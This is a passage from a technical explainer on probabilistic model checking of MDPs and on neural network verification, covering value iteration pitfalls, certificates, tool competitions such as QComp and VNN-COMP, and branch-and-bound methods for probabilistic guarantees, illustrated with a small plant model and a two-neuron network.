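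For finite MDPs, questions about probabilities 0 and 1 can therefore be answered from the graph of possible steps alone. Some policy reaches a target with positive probability exactly when a path leads to it, which ordinary graph search can determine. To find the states from which every policy reaches the target with positive probability, Forejt and colleagues search backwards, starting with the target and repeatedly adding each state in which every available action can lead into the set. In the plant, with Accident as the target, this search adds no states, because Warning offers "halt" and Running cannot lead directly to Accident. So from each of the other three states, some policy reaches Accident with probability 0.

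Every policy reaches a target with probability 1 if the system cannot first enter a state from which some policy avoids the target forever. The algorithm finds those states, then removes every state that can lead to them. If the target is Finished, Accident is such a state. The algorithm removes Warning, because "continue" can lead to Accident, and then Running, because it can lead to Warning. If reaching either Finished or Accident counts as reaching the target, the algorithm removes nothing, which confirms that the plant's run ends with probability 1 under every policy.

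Finding out whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1 takes two searches, one inside the other. Chatterjee and colleagues write the result as

νY. μX. (Goal ∪ Apre(Y, X)).

Apre(Y, X) contains the states that have an action whose possible successors all lie in Y and include at least one in X. The algorithm finds the smallest fixed point (μ) by growing X from the empty set, and the largest (ν) by shrinking Y from the set of all states. Each time X stops growing, it becomes the new Y, and the algorithm grows X from the empty set again.

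The following table shows Y for the goal Finished, first for the plant as it is and then for a version without the "halt" action.

| After inner search | Both actions | Only "continue" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four states | all four states |
| 1 | Running, Warning, Finished | Running, Warning, Finished |
| 2 | no change | Running, Finished |
| 3 | | Finished |

The first inner search excludes Accident, since no path leads from there to Finished. When both actions are available, Warning remains in Y because the operator can halt. When only "continue" is available, Warning leaves Y because it can lead to Accident, and Running then leaves Y because it can lead to Warning.

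Both conditions in Apre are necessary. Requiring all successors to lie in Y keeps the policy away from traps such as Accident, and requiring at least one to lie in X ensures progress. For example, if the operator could also wait in Warning, waiting forever would avoid Accident but never reach Finished. When both conditions hold, the policy can still reach the goal from every state it can enter, so it reaches the goal with probability 1, by the same reasoning as for the end of the plant's run.

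This definition of correctness goes back to the 1980s. In 1985, Moshe Vardi modelled concurrent probabilistic programs as Markov chains with additional states in which a scheduler chooses the next step. A program was correct if it met its specification with probability 1 even under the worst scheduler. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), Courcoubetis and Yannakakis reduced the time needed to check LTL specifications from triply to doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For concurrent programs, they build an automaton that accepts runs that violate the specification and check whether the program produces such runs with probability 0.

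Later methods analyse the combined graph of program and automaton through its end components. An end component is a set of states and actions in which a policy can stay forever and still get from any state to any other. Baier states that, under any policy, a run eventually settles in an end component with probability 1 and visits all its states infinitely often. So a model checker only has to find the end components that satisfy the specification and analyse whether the system reaches them. The plant has two end components, Finished and Accident. Running and Warning do not form one, because each pass through Running can end the run.

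### What a refuted invariant leaves open

The path Running, Warning, Accident refutes the invariant whether the probability of an accident after "continue" is 0.01 or one in a trillion. If the probability of moving from Running to Finished falls from 0.9 to one in a million, and the probability of moving to Warning rises by the same amount, the graph algorithms still give the same answers. Yet the continuing policy now causes an accident in about 99.99% of runs, compared with 0.11% in the original plant. Chatterjee and colleagues value these answers because errors in the probabilities do not easily change them, but for the same reason the answers cannot be used to distinguish a negligible risk from a near-certain accident.

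Refuting a probability bound can also require more than one path. With a limit of 0.001 on the original plant, the shortest path to Accident has a probability equal to the limit, so a model checker has to add the path with one extra loop to exceed it.

Forejt and colleagues also use the graph algorithms in such calculations to identify the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, which saves time and can reduce rounding errors. For the highest probability of an accident in the plant, they fix the value at 0 for Finished and 1 for Accident, so numerical methods are needed only for Running and Warning.

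## How model checkers compute probabilities and expected costs

To check a bound such as P≤0.002 (F Accident), a model checker computes the probability of an accident or an upper bound on it. It does this by writing one equation for each state and solving the equations together.

### Equations for a fixed policy

Let *x* be the probability that the plant ever enters Accident from Running under the continuing policy, and let *w* be the same probability from Warning. From Running, an accident is possible only by way of Warning. From Warning, the accident either happens at once or the plant returns to Running. This gives two equations:

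*x* = 0.1 *w*

*w* = 0.01 + 0.99 *x*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 0.1 (0.01 + 0.99 *x*), so 0.901 *x* = 0.001 and *x* = 1/901, or about 0.00111.

Expected costs follow the same pattern, with the cost of each step added. Each visit to Running costs 1, and each use of "continue" costs 10 on average. If *E* is the expected cost from Running and *D* is the expected cost from Warning, then *E* = 1 + 0.1 *D* and *D* = 10 + 0.99 *E*. Substituting for *D* gives *E* = 1 + 0.1 (10 + 0.99 *E*), so *E* = 2/0.901, or about 2.22.

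In a finite Markov chain, the probability of reaching the target is 1 from the target itself. From any other state, it is the average of the probabilities from that state's successors, weighted by the step probabilities. A chain with a million undecided states gives a million linear equations in a million unknowns.

### Choosing between actions

In an MDP, each equation takes the maximum or minimum value over the available actions. For the highest accident probability in the plant, the equation for Warning becomes *w* = max {0, 0.01 + 0.99 *x*}, where the 0 comes from halting. For the lowest expected cost, it becomes *D* = min {20, 10 + 0.99 *E*}. These are the plant's optimality equations, or Bellman equations. Model checkers have three main ways to solve them.

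A linear programme minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. The maximum in the equation for *w* turns into one inequality per action:

minimise *x* + *w* subject to *x* ≥ 0.1 *w*, *w* ≥ 0 and *w* ≥ 0.01 + 0.99 *x*.

The true probabilities satisfy these inequalities, and any other pair of numbers that satisfies them is at least as large, so the true probabilities are the minimum. To find the lowest expected cost, the programme maximises *E* + *D* subject to *E* ≤ 1 + 0.1 *D*, *D* ≤ 20 and *D* ≤ 10 + 0.99 *E*.

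Policy iteration starts with any policy, solves its equations and then looks for actions that would improve the result. Suppose it starts with halting, for which *D* = 20 and *E* = 3. Continuing at one warning and halting at any later one would cost 10 + 0.99 × 3 = 12.97, which is less than 20, so the algorithm switches to "continue". The new values are *E* = 2.22 and *D* = 12.20. Halting would now cost more, so the algorithm stops. Policy iteration always terminates, because each new policy improves on the last and there are only finitely many policies without memory or randomness. The same comparison gives the break-even accident cost of 1,703, at which continuing costs as much as halting: 0.01 × 1,703 + 2.97 = 20.

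Value iteration approximates the solution by repeated substitution instead of solving the equations directly. It sets all unknown values to 0, inserts them into the right-hand sides of the equations, and repeats this with the results. After *n* rounds, the value for a state is the highest probability of an accident within *n* steps. For Running, this is 0.001 after two rounds, 0.001099 after four and 0.0011088 after six. The values never fall and approach 1/901 from below. The Gauss-Seidel variant uses each new value immediately instead of waiting for the next round.

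According to *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020), linear programming gives exact answers in polynomial time, whereas value iteration can take exponential time to reach a given precision but is often much faster in practice. Forejt and colleagues left linear programming out of their timings because it could not handle their models, which had between 166,016 and 1.9 million states. The smallest model, a consensus protocol, was among the slowest for value iteration, taking 70,681 rounds and 369 seconds for one property. Gauss-Seidel roughly halved both figures. A wireless network protocol with 1.6 million states took only 825 rounds and 2.3 seconds, so the number of rounds can matter more than the number of states.

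### Why the graph analysis comes first

The plant stays in Finished forever, so the equation for that state is *f* = *f*, which every number satisfies. If a solver chose *f* = 1, the other equations would give 1 for every other state too, and the tool would report that an accident is certain. The graph algorithms prevent this by identifying the states that cannot reach the target and fixing their values at 0. In a finite Markov chain, the remaining equations then have exactly one solution.

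In an MDP, end components can again give the equations more than one solution. Suppose the operator could also wait in Warning at no cost. The equation for the highest accident probability would then be *w* = max {*w*, 0, 0.01 + 0.99 *x*}. The values *w* = 1 and *x* = 0.1 satisfy this equation, but the true value of *w* is still 10/901. The correct solution is the smallest one, which value iteration approaches because it starts from 0.

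Starting from 0 gives the wrong answer for the lowest expected cost. The equation is now *D* = min {*D*, 20, 10 + 0.99 *E*}, so *D* stays at 0 and value iteration reports *E* = 1. Waiting forever adds no cost, but such a run never reaches the target, so its cost is infinite by convention. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) gives an example where the same effect produces 0 instead of the true expected cost of 0.6. The remedy is to merge each zero-cost end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. In the plant, this removes waiting and restores the cost of 2.22. Hartmanns and Kaminski consider such components rare in practice because costs often represent time, but a sound tool still has to handle them.

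Model checkers also need graph analysis to apply the convention on infinite costs, because the lowest expected cost is finite only if some policy reaches the target with probability 1. The highest expected cost is finite only if every policy does.

An alternative is to average only over the runs that reach the target. This would be a bad measure of safety for the plant because it leaves out every run with an accident. Among the runs that reach Finished, continuing costs 1.11 on average and halting costs 3. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) shows that such conditional averages are also harder to compute. In the paper's example, the policy with the highest conditional average has to count how often it has taken a gamble, and the best number of gambles depends on a cost in a part of the model that the run can no longer reach.

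### How value iteration can stop too early

Value iteration usually approaches the answer without reaching it, so the tool needs a stopping rule. Traditionally, it stops when no value has changed by more than a small tolerance, often 10⁻⁶, in the last round. But values that are converging slowly can meet this test while still far from the answer.

For example, a system might have a single undecided state, where it stays at each step with probability 1 − 10⁻⁷ and otherwise moves to Accident or to a safe final state with equal chance. It eventually leaves the undecided state with probability 1, so the accident probability is 0.5. In the first round, value iteration raises the estimated accident probability from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁸. This change is below the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the tool stops and reports almost 0. A relative test, which divides the change by the current value, stops after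 about 953,000 rounds at 0.045. To come within 10⁻⁶ of the true value, the tool would need about 131 million rounds.

These underestimates are dangerous when the requirement sets an upper limit on the probability of an accident. A tool using either test would accept a limit of 0.05 for a system that has an accident in half of its runs. Underestimates do less harm when the requirement sets a minimum, such as a probability of at least 0.99 of reaching a safe shutdown, because they can only cause false alarms. An underestimate that exceeds an upper limit still proves that the system violates the limit.

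The problem also occurs in less extreme models. In a four-state example from Forejt and colleagues, a tolerance of 0.001 leaves an error of 0.00151. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's example, value iteration with a tolerance of 0.05 stops at 0.42, although the true value is 0.5. They stress that the tolerance has, in general, no formal relation to the final error. They also report that the problem was first demonstrated on specially constructed models but has since appeared in benchmarks and real case studies. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, still described value iteration as the default method of two leading model checkers, PRISM and Storm.

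### Bounds from above and below

Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege proposed in 2014, runs value iteration twice. One sequence starts from 0 and rises, and the other starts from 1 and falls. The true value always lies between them, so the gap is a guaranteed limit on the error. For the highest accident probability from Running, the two sequences develop as follows:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
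|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0109 |
| 5 | 0.001099 | 0.00208 |
| 7 | 0.001109 | 0.00121 |

By round 7, the upper bound has fallen below 0.002, which proves the requirement P≤0.002 (F Accident). The tool can stop there without computing the exact probability.

The upper sequence converges to the right value only if the equations have a single solution. If the operator could wait in Warning, the upper bound for that state would stay at 1 forever, so the tool must merge end components first. Expected costs have no obvious upper bound to start from. Tools can derive one from the model, but Hartmanns and Kaminski report that it is usually so high that the sequence takes many rounds to come down. Interval iteration also does not speed up slow models. In the example with the slow loop, it does not stop early with a wrong answer, but it needs about 138 million rounds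 to narrow the gap to 10⁻⁶.

Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration can be much faster on such models. It computes the probability *a* that the system has reached the target within *k* steps and the probability *u* that the run is still undecided. In the slow loop, a run that is undecided after one step is back where it started, so the accident probability *v* satisfies *v* = *a* + *u* *v*. A single iteration therefore gives *v* = *a*/(1 − *u*) = 5 × 10⁻⁸/10⁻⁷ = 0.5. In a Markov chain with several undecided states, the smallest and largest values of *a*/(1 − *u*) among them bound the probability of reaching the target from each of these states.

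Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration relies on ordinary value iteration usually getting close to the answer. It runs the ordinary method until the values settle, adds a small margin to guess an upper bound, and applies the equations to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. If every value rises, the guess was too low, and the method returns to ordinary value iteration with a smaller tolerance.

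In their example, the method rejects the first guess, 0.47, because the next round raises it to 0.476. A later guess of 0.524 falls to 0.519, which confirms it is above the true value of 0.5. In the slow loop, the method would immediately reject the false result near 0. For probabilities, the method does not need to merge end components. Difficult models may require many guesses, which can make it slower than the other two methods.

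### Rounding errors and exact arithmetic

All these bounds depend on exact arithmetic, but tools usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Rounding to the nearest floating-point number can push an upper bound slightly below the true value. Safe rounding keeps the bounds valid by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but it may slow the calculation or prevent the bounds from meeting.

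The other option is to calculate with exact fractions, which gives the result of 1/901 for the plant. In large models, the numerators and denominators can become very long. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found policy iteration with exact fractions to be practical in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. Policy iteration and interval iteration each solved many benchmark problems that the other did not.

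### Certificates for probabilities and costs

A model checker that uses exact arithmetic can still contain programming errors. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore have the tool produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching a target, the certificate gives one number per state. The simpler program verifies that the target's number is 1 and that, for every action in every other state, the average of the next states' numbers, weighted by their probabilities, is no higher than the current state's number.

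For the plant, one such list assigns 0.002 to Running, 0.012 to Warning, 0 to Finished and 1 to Accident. From Running, the average value over the next states is 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0012, which is below 0.002. From Warning, halting gives 0 and continuing gives 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.01198, which is below 0.012. These checks prove that the accident probability from Running is at most 0.002 under every policy, because the assigned values are upper bounds on the probability of an accident within zero steps, and if they are upper bounds for *n* steps, the inequalities ensure that they are also upper bounds for *n* + 1 steps.

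If a certificate assigns 0 to a state, every possible successor must also have the value 0, because any positive value would raise the average above 0. The states with value 0 therefore form an inductive invariant, and the checker can confirm this without knowing how large the step probabilities are.

Certificates for other bounds need more information. Suppose again that the operator can wait in Warning, and someone claims that the highest accident probability from there is at least 1. Waiting preserves the value 1, so comparing averages would not show that the claim is false. The certificate must therefore also list distances to the target, counting only actions that support the claimed values. Waiting leads only back to Warning, so the distance from Warning to the target is infinite and the checker rejects the claim.

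| Claim | What the checker verifies in each state outside the target |
|---|---|
| Highest probability is at most *x* | Under every action, the average next value is at most *x* |
| Highest probability is at least *x* | Some action has an average next value of at least *x*, and if *x* is above 0, such actions can lead to the target |
| Highest expected cost is at most *x* | Under every action, the cost plus the average next value is at most *x*, and if *x* is finite, the target can be reached under every policy |
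| Lowest expected cost is at most *x* | Some action has a cost plus average next value of at most *x*, and if *x* is finite, such actions can lead to the target |

To prove that the plant's lowest expected cost is at most 2.5, a certificate can assign 2.5 to Running, 12.5 to Warning and 0 to the two final states. The calculation then gives 1 + 0.1 × 12.5 = 2.25 for Running and 10 + 0.99 × 2.5 = 12.475 for continuing from Warning, both below the assigned values. Halting from Warning costs 20, which is above its assigned value, so the policy that achieves the bound is to continue.

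Farkas certificates, an older type, come from linear programming. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the original version certifies one fixed bound for the initial state, whereas fixed-point certificates give bounds for all states.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, that a valid certificate always implies its claim. They also used it to generate a verified checker that calculates with exact fractions. Engineers write models in a compact language, and Storm expands them into the full list of states and steps before the checker runs. Nobody has verified this expansion or the code that reads the files, so the certificate proves a bound for the expanded MDP, which could differ from the model the engineer wrote.

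A version of Storm extended with certificates was tested on 447 problems, each with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. With default rounding, interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, so rounding errors matter in practice. The best variant combined safe rounding with smoothing, which moves each value only part of the way towards its new value in each round. Together, this variant and exact policy iteration certified 396 of the 447 problems.

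Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as ordinary exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary interval iteration. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually exceeded the time limit for models with more than 10 million. The verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states, and spent much of that time reading the files.

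### Counterexamples with many paths

The probability of reaching a target is the sum of the probabilities of all finite paths that end when they first reach it. A counterexample to an upper bound on this probability is therefore a set of such paths whose total probability exceeds the bound, and the set may need more than one path.

Under the continuing policy, the path to Accident with *n* extra loops has probability 0.001 × 0.099ⁿ. It takes three paths to show that the accident probability exceeds a limit of 0.0011, because the first two add up to 0.001099 and the third raises the total to 0.0011088. A requirement that the accident probability be strictly below 1/901 is also false, but no finite set of paths can prove that it is false, because the total approaches 1/901 without reaching it.

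If a requirement covers every policy, a counterexample must include the policy as well as its paths, because the probabilities of paths under different policies cannot be meaningfully added. For a limit on expected cost, each path contributes its probability times its cost. The halting policy has two paths, which contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 21 = 2.1. Both paths are needed to exceed the limit of 2.5.

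A set of paths can be too large to read. In the system with the slow loop, refuting a limit of 0.001 takes about 20,000 paths, which differ only in how often they repeat the loop. A tool can instead present a witnessing subsystem, a part of the model that exceeds the limit on its own. Here it consists of the undecided state, its loop and the step to Accident. Chatterjee and colleagues note that checking such a subsystem takes more computation than checking a certificate, because the checker has to calculate the subsystem's probability.

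### Comparisons of tools

Since 2019, developers have compared their tools in friendly competitions called QComp. In the first, the organisers accepted results within a relative error of 10⁻³, including those from ordinary value iteration. The correct answers were known in advance, so teams could have tuned their stopping tests to each problem. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues) reports that the participants agreed on a common tolerance of 10⁻⁶ to prevent this. The rules still put tools with guaranteed bounds at a disadvantage, because these tools spent extra time computing guarantees that the competition did not reward.

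The 2020 competition therefore had separate tracks for different guarantees. The nine tools included the Modest Toolset's model checker, mcsta, and its simulator, modes.

| Required result | Tools that took part |
|---|---|
| Exact fraction | Storm |
| Exact apart from floating-point errors | mcsta, Storm |
| Relative error always at most 10⁻⁶ | mcsta, PET, PRISM, Storm |
| Relative error at most 0.05 with probability 0.95 | DFTRES, mcsta, modes, PET, PRISM, STAMINA, Storm |
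| Relative error at most 10⁻³, without a guarantee | all nine |

Only four of the nine tools entered the track that required a guaranteed error of at most 10⁻⁶, and floating-point errors could affect results even in that track.

Simulators such as modes and DFTRES estimate probabilities from random runs. They don't need to store the whole model, but their guarantees are statistical, and rare events require many runs. Estimating the plant's accident probability to within 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 1.4 million runs. For a probability of one in a billion, the same accuracy and confidence would take about 1.5 trillion. Simulation also cannot directly find the worst policy in an MDP.

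The competitions did not produce an overall ranking. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* that some tools could solve many kinds of problem, while others were much faster than their rivals on a few specialised tasks. They consider tool support for basic probabilities and expected costs mature, so the 2023 competition moved on to harder problems such as games and systems whose state is only partly observable. Storm has also expanded to support partly observable systems and models whose probabilities are known only as intervals, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

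Large models remain a problem even for the basic calculations. In *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement*, Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou (2026) cite recent benchmarks in which PRISM and Storm run out of time on large instances. Their method divides the model into blocks and concentrates on those where the values differ most. On models with up to a million states, it was up to twice as fast as PRISM. They prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal under certain assumptions. But the method decides when to stop by comparing successive values, so an engineer would still need a separate check, such as a certificate, to use its results as proof of a safety bound.

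## What neural network verifiers can prove about all inputs and about averages

A model checker can list the states of a finite model or describe them with a formula. A neural network usually takes real numbers as inputs, such as sensor readings or the brightness of pixels, so a verifier has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once. The requirements still come in two kinds. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, state both with a function *g* that is negative when the network's output for an input *x* is unsafe. In simplified form:

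- All inputs: *g*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in a given set.
- Probability: Pr(*g*(*x*) ≥ 0) ≥ η when *x* follows a given probability distribution.

A guarantee about all inputs corresponds to an invariant, and a bound on the probability of an unsafe input corresponds to a PCTL probability bound, except that both concern a single use of the network instead of a run. In a continuous network, every unsafe input has a small region of unsafe inputs around it. If the input distribution gives each such region a positive probability, then proving that the probability of an unsafe input is 0 also proves that no input is unsafe.

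### Bounding a network's output

A network consists of layers of neurons. In the simplest type, each neuron calculates a preactivation, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and applies a fixed function to it. The most common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

An invented network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show the main ideas. It reads one sensor value *x* between −1 and 1 and calculates

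*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), *y* = 1.5 − *h*₁ − *h*₂.

The output is safe if *y* ≥ 0. Since *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the distance of *x* from 0, the smallest possible output is 0.5 and the network is safe. Real networks don't simplify this easily, so a verifier has to prove safety without this shortcut.

Bound propagation starts with limits on the inputs and computes limits for each layer in turn. Its simplest version, interval arithmetic, stores a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Here both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between −0.5 and 1.5. These limits are correct but too loose to be useful, because they allow both neurons to equal 1 at once, which no input can cause.

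Linear bound propagation, used in methods such as CROWN, tracks how each neuron depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, the line (1 + *x*)/2 is never below *h*₁, and the line (1 − *x*)/2 is never below *h*₂. The two lines add up to 1 for every *x*, so *y* is at least 0.5. In this case the bound is exact and proves the network safe. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the neurons accumulate from layer to layer, and the result is often inconclusive. As with the over-approximations in model checking, a true claim may go unproved, but any claim the bounds do prove is true.

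### Branch and bound for all inputs

When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier uses branch and bound. It divides the problem into parts, called branches, and tries again on each, because bounds are tighter on smaller regions. The verifier discards a branch once its lower bound shows that every input in it is safe. If the upper bound of a branch is negative, every input in it is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise the verifier splits the branch again. Once no branches remain, it has proved the requirement.

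In the example, splitting the input range once at *x* = 0 makes interval arithmetic sufficient. For inputs from 0 to 1, *h*₂ is 0, so *y* lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half is symmetrical.

If the constant is changed from 1.5 to 0.9, outputs are negative whenever *x* is more than 0.9 away from 0. After five rounds of halving, the upper bound for inputs from 0.9375 to 1 is −0.0375, which refutes the requirement. A verifier that first tries a few inputs can finish much sooner, since *x* = 1 gives −0.1.

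A verifier can split on a hidden neuron instead of halving an input's range, treating negative and nonnegative preactivations as separate cases. Within each case the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. A network has finitely many neurons, so this search must end, although the problem is NP-hard and the number of branches can grow exponentially.

### What the verification competition measures

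Developers compare tools for the all-inputs problem in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The round held in July 2025 had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The remaining tools finished in this order:

| Place | Tool | Main technique |
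|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | a SAT-style search combined with bounds |
| 3 | PyRAT | geometric enclosures of the possible outputs, with branch and bound |
| 4 | CORA | geometric enclosures, with splits on inputs and neurons |
| 5 | NNV | sampling, then increasingly exact enclosures |
| 6 | nnenum | enclosures at several levels of precision |
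| 7 | SobolBox | sampling and local optimisation |

NNV and nnenum swap places under an alternative scoring scheme. The organisers' website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, listed the next round of VNN-COMP for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

The largest network in the 2025 round was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The difficulty of verification depends on the claim as well as the network's size. Some VGG16 problems allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The ACAS Xu networks, designed to prevent collisions between crewless aircraft, have only about 13,000 parameters and five inputs each, but they have been a standard test for years.

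Transformers, the architecture behind language models, appear in the benchmarks only as small networks. The benchmark devoted to them has two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, each with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them small and replaced one of the usual components to make verification easier. The networks classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The verifier has 100 seconds per image to prove that the classification stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range. Such a proof covers only that image and versions of it within this limit.

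The competition also doesn't check proofs, and tools don't have to supply a certificate when they answer "safe". Organisers can confirm a claimed violation by running the network on the counterexample. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation if and only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false claim of safety can therefore earn points if no competing tool finds a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "safe" gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right.

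SobolBox's developer describes its "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, since they rest on samples and optimisation. NNV includes an option for networks too large for its other methods, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees. In contrast, PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding errors.

### Measuring the unsafe region

For a probability requirement, one unsafe input can't disprove the requirement unless the threshold is 1, so the verifier has to measure the total probability of the unsafe inputs. PV, an algorithm developed by Boetius and colleagues, still uses branch and bound. It adds the probability of each safe branch to a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and subtracts the probability of each unsafe branch from an upper bound, which starts at 1. The search ends when both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold.

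Suppose the sensor value in the example is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the output is *y* = 0.9 − *h*₁ − *h*₂. The true probability of a safe output is 0.9. The table uses interval arithmetic and halves every undecided branch in each round:

| Round | Undecided distances of *x* from 0 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
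| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.875 to 0.9375 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| 6 | 0.875 to 0.90625 | 0.875 | 0.90625 |

Round 4 proves a requirement of at least 0.85, although an eighth of the inputs remain undecided. Round 5 refutes a requirement of at least 0.95. If the requirement were at least 0.9, the search would never end, because the bounds approach 0.9 without reaching it. Boetius and colleagues exclude this case from their proof that PV eventually decides every problem, and suggest tightening the requirement slightly to avoid it.

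PV selects the branches with the largest probabilities first, because settling them tightens the bounds most. It always splits the input space into boxes, which are regions with a separate range for each input. For many distributions, the probability of a box has a simple formula. PV can also verify requirements that combine several probabilities, such as that a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for advantaged ones.

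On ACAS Xu, PV bounded the probabilities of the network's five possible recommendations around 25 reference inputs, which makes 125 problems. PV took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most, on an ordinary desktop without a graphics processor. The reported average for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner, was 33 minutes on better hardware. The comparison is inexact because SpaceScanner's code is not public and Boetius and colleagues had to choose their own reference inputs at random, but these differences probably don't explain a gap of more than 90 times.

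A further experiment measured how often three ACAS Xu networks violate a safety property when all inputs in its range are equally likely. The table compares PV's bounds on the violation rate with the exact values from ProVe_SLR and with upper bounds from ε-ProVe, a statistical tool whose bounds hold with 99.9 per cent confidence:

| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | Exact value (time) | ε-ProVe (time) |
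|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | at most 3.61% (65 s) |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | at most 0.73% (20 s) |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | at most 4.52% (57 s) |

For two of the three networks, PV had a tighter upper bound after 10 seconds than the statistical tool had after about a minute, and PV's bound can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample. But PV produced a tighter bound in less time in only 13 of the 36 cases tested. The table also shows that measuring the unsafe region takes much more work than proving that unsafe inputs exist. For N₄,₃ and N₅,₈, PV's lower bound was above zero within 10 seconds, which is enough to prove they exist, but after an hour its upper and lower bounds were still about 0.6 percentage points apart.

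Boetius and colleagues tested PV on MiniACSIncome, a benchmark they built from US census data. A network with ten hidden neurons predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the verifier has to decide whether the network treats men and women similarly. The number of input combinations grows from two with one input to 2.4 billion with eight. PV solved each version with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight.

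With four inputs, PV's running time hardly changed as the network grew, even to 10,000 hidden neurons. Boetius and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the larger networks were no better at the task and their boundary between the two answers may have been just as simple.

PV's soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but its program does not correct for floating-point errors, so its bounds carry the same risk of rounding error as those of ordinary interval iteration.

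### Splitting on hidden neurons instead

Splitting the input space into boxes becomes impractical when a network has many inputs. Halving the range of every input once produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about 10²³⁶ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) therefore splits on hidden neurons, as the leading tools for the all-inputs problem do.

In the two-neuron example, the linear bounds without a split are so loose that they only place the probability of a safe output between 0 and 1. The algorithm then separates the cases *x* ≥ 0 and *x* < 0, which makes *h*₁ a straight line in each. With 0 as the lower line for *h*₂, the case *x* ≥ 0 contributes between 0.4 and 0.45 to the probability, and the case *x* < 0 contributes between 0.4 and 0.5, so the total lies between 0.8 and 0.95. Splitting on *h*₂ as well removes the last approximation, and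 both bounds become exactly 0.9. This search can therefore decide a threshold of 0.9, which splitting the input never does.

BaB-prob has two rules for choosing the next neuron to split. One works through the layers in order, so the neuron it splits never depends on an earlier approximation. The other estimates which split would tighten the output bounds most, and skips neurons whose bounds are still too uncertain.

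Wang and Tsiotras tested both on networks with random noise added to the inputs. They asked whether the network kept preferring the correct answer to one randomly chosen wrong answer with probability at least 0.95. The competitors were PV and PROVEN, an older method that calculates linear bounds once without splitting. The table gives the percentage of problems that each method decided within two minutes, for a selection of the tests:

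| Test | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, by layer | BaB-prob, by estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 56.7 | 20.0 |
| MNIST digits, 2 convolutional layers, 64 channels | 784 | 36.7 | 0 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3.3 | 0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
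| CIFAR-100 photos (VNN-COMP) | 3,072 | 49.0 | 7.0 | 52.0 | 57.0 |
| Sentence classification (VNN-COMP) | 30 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
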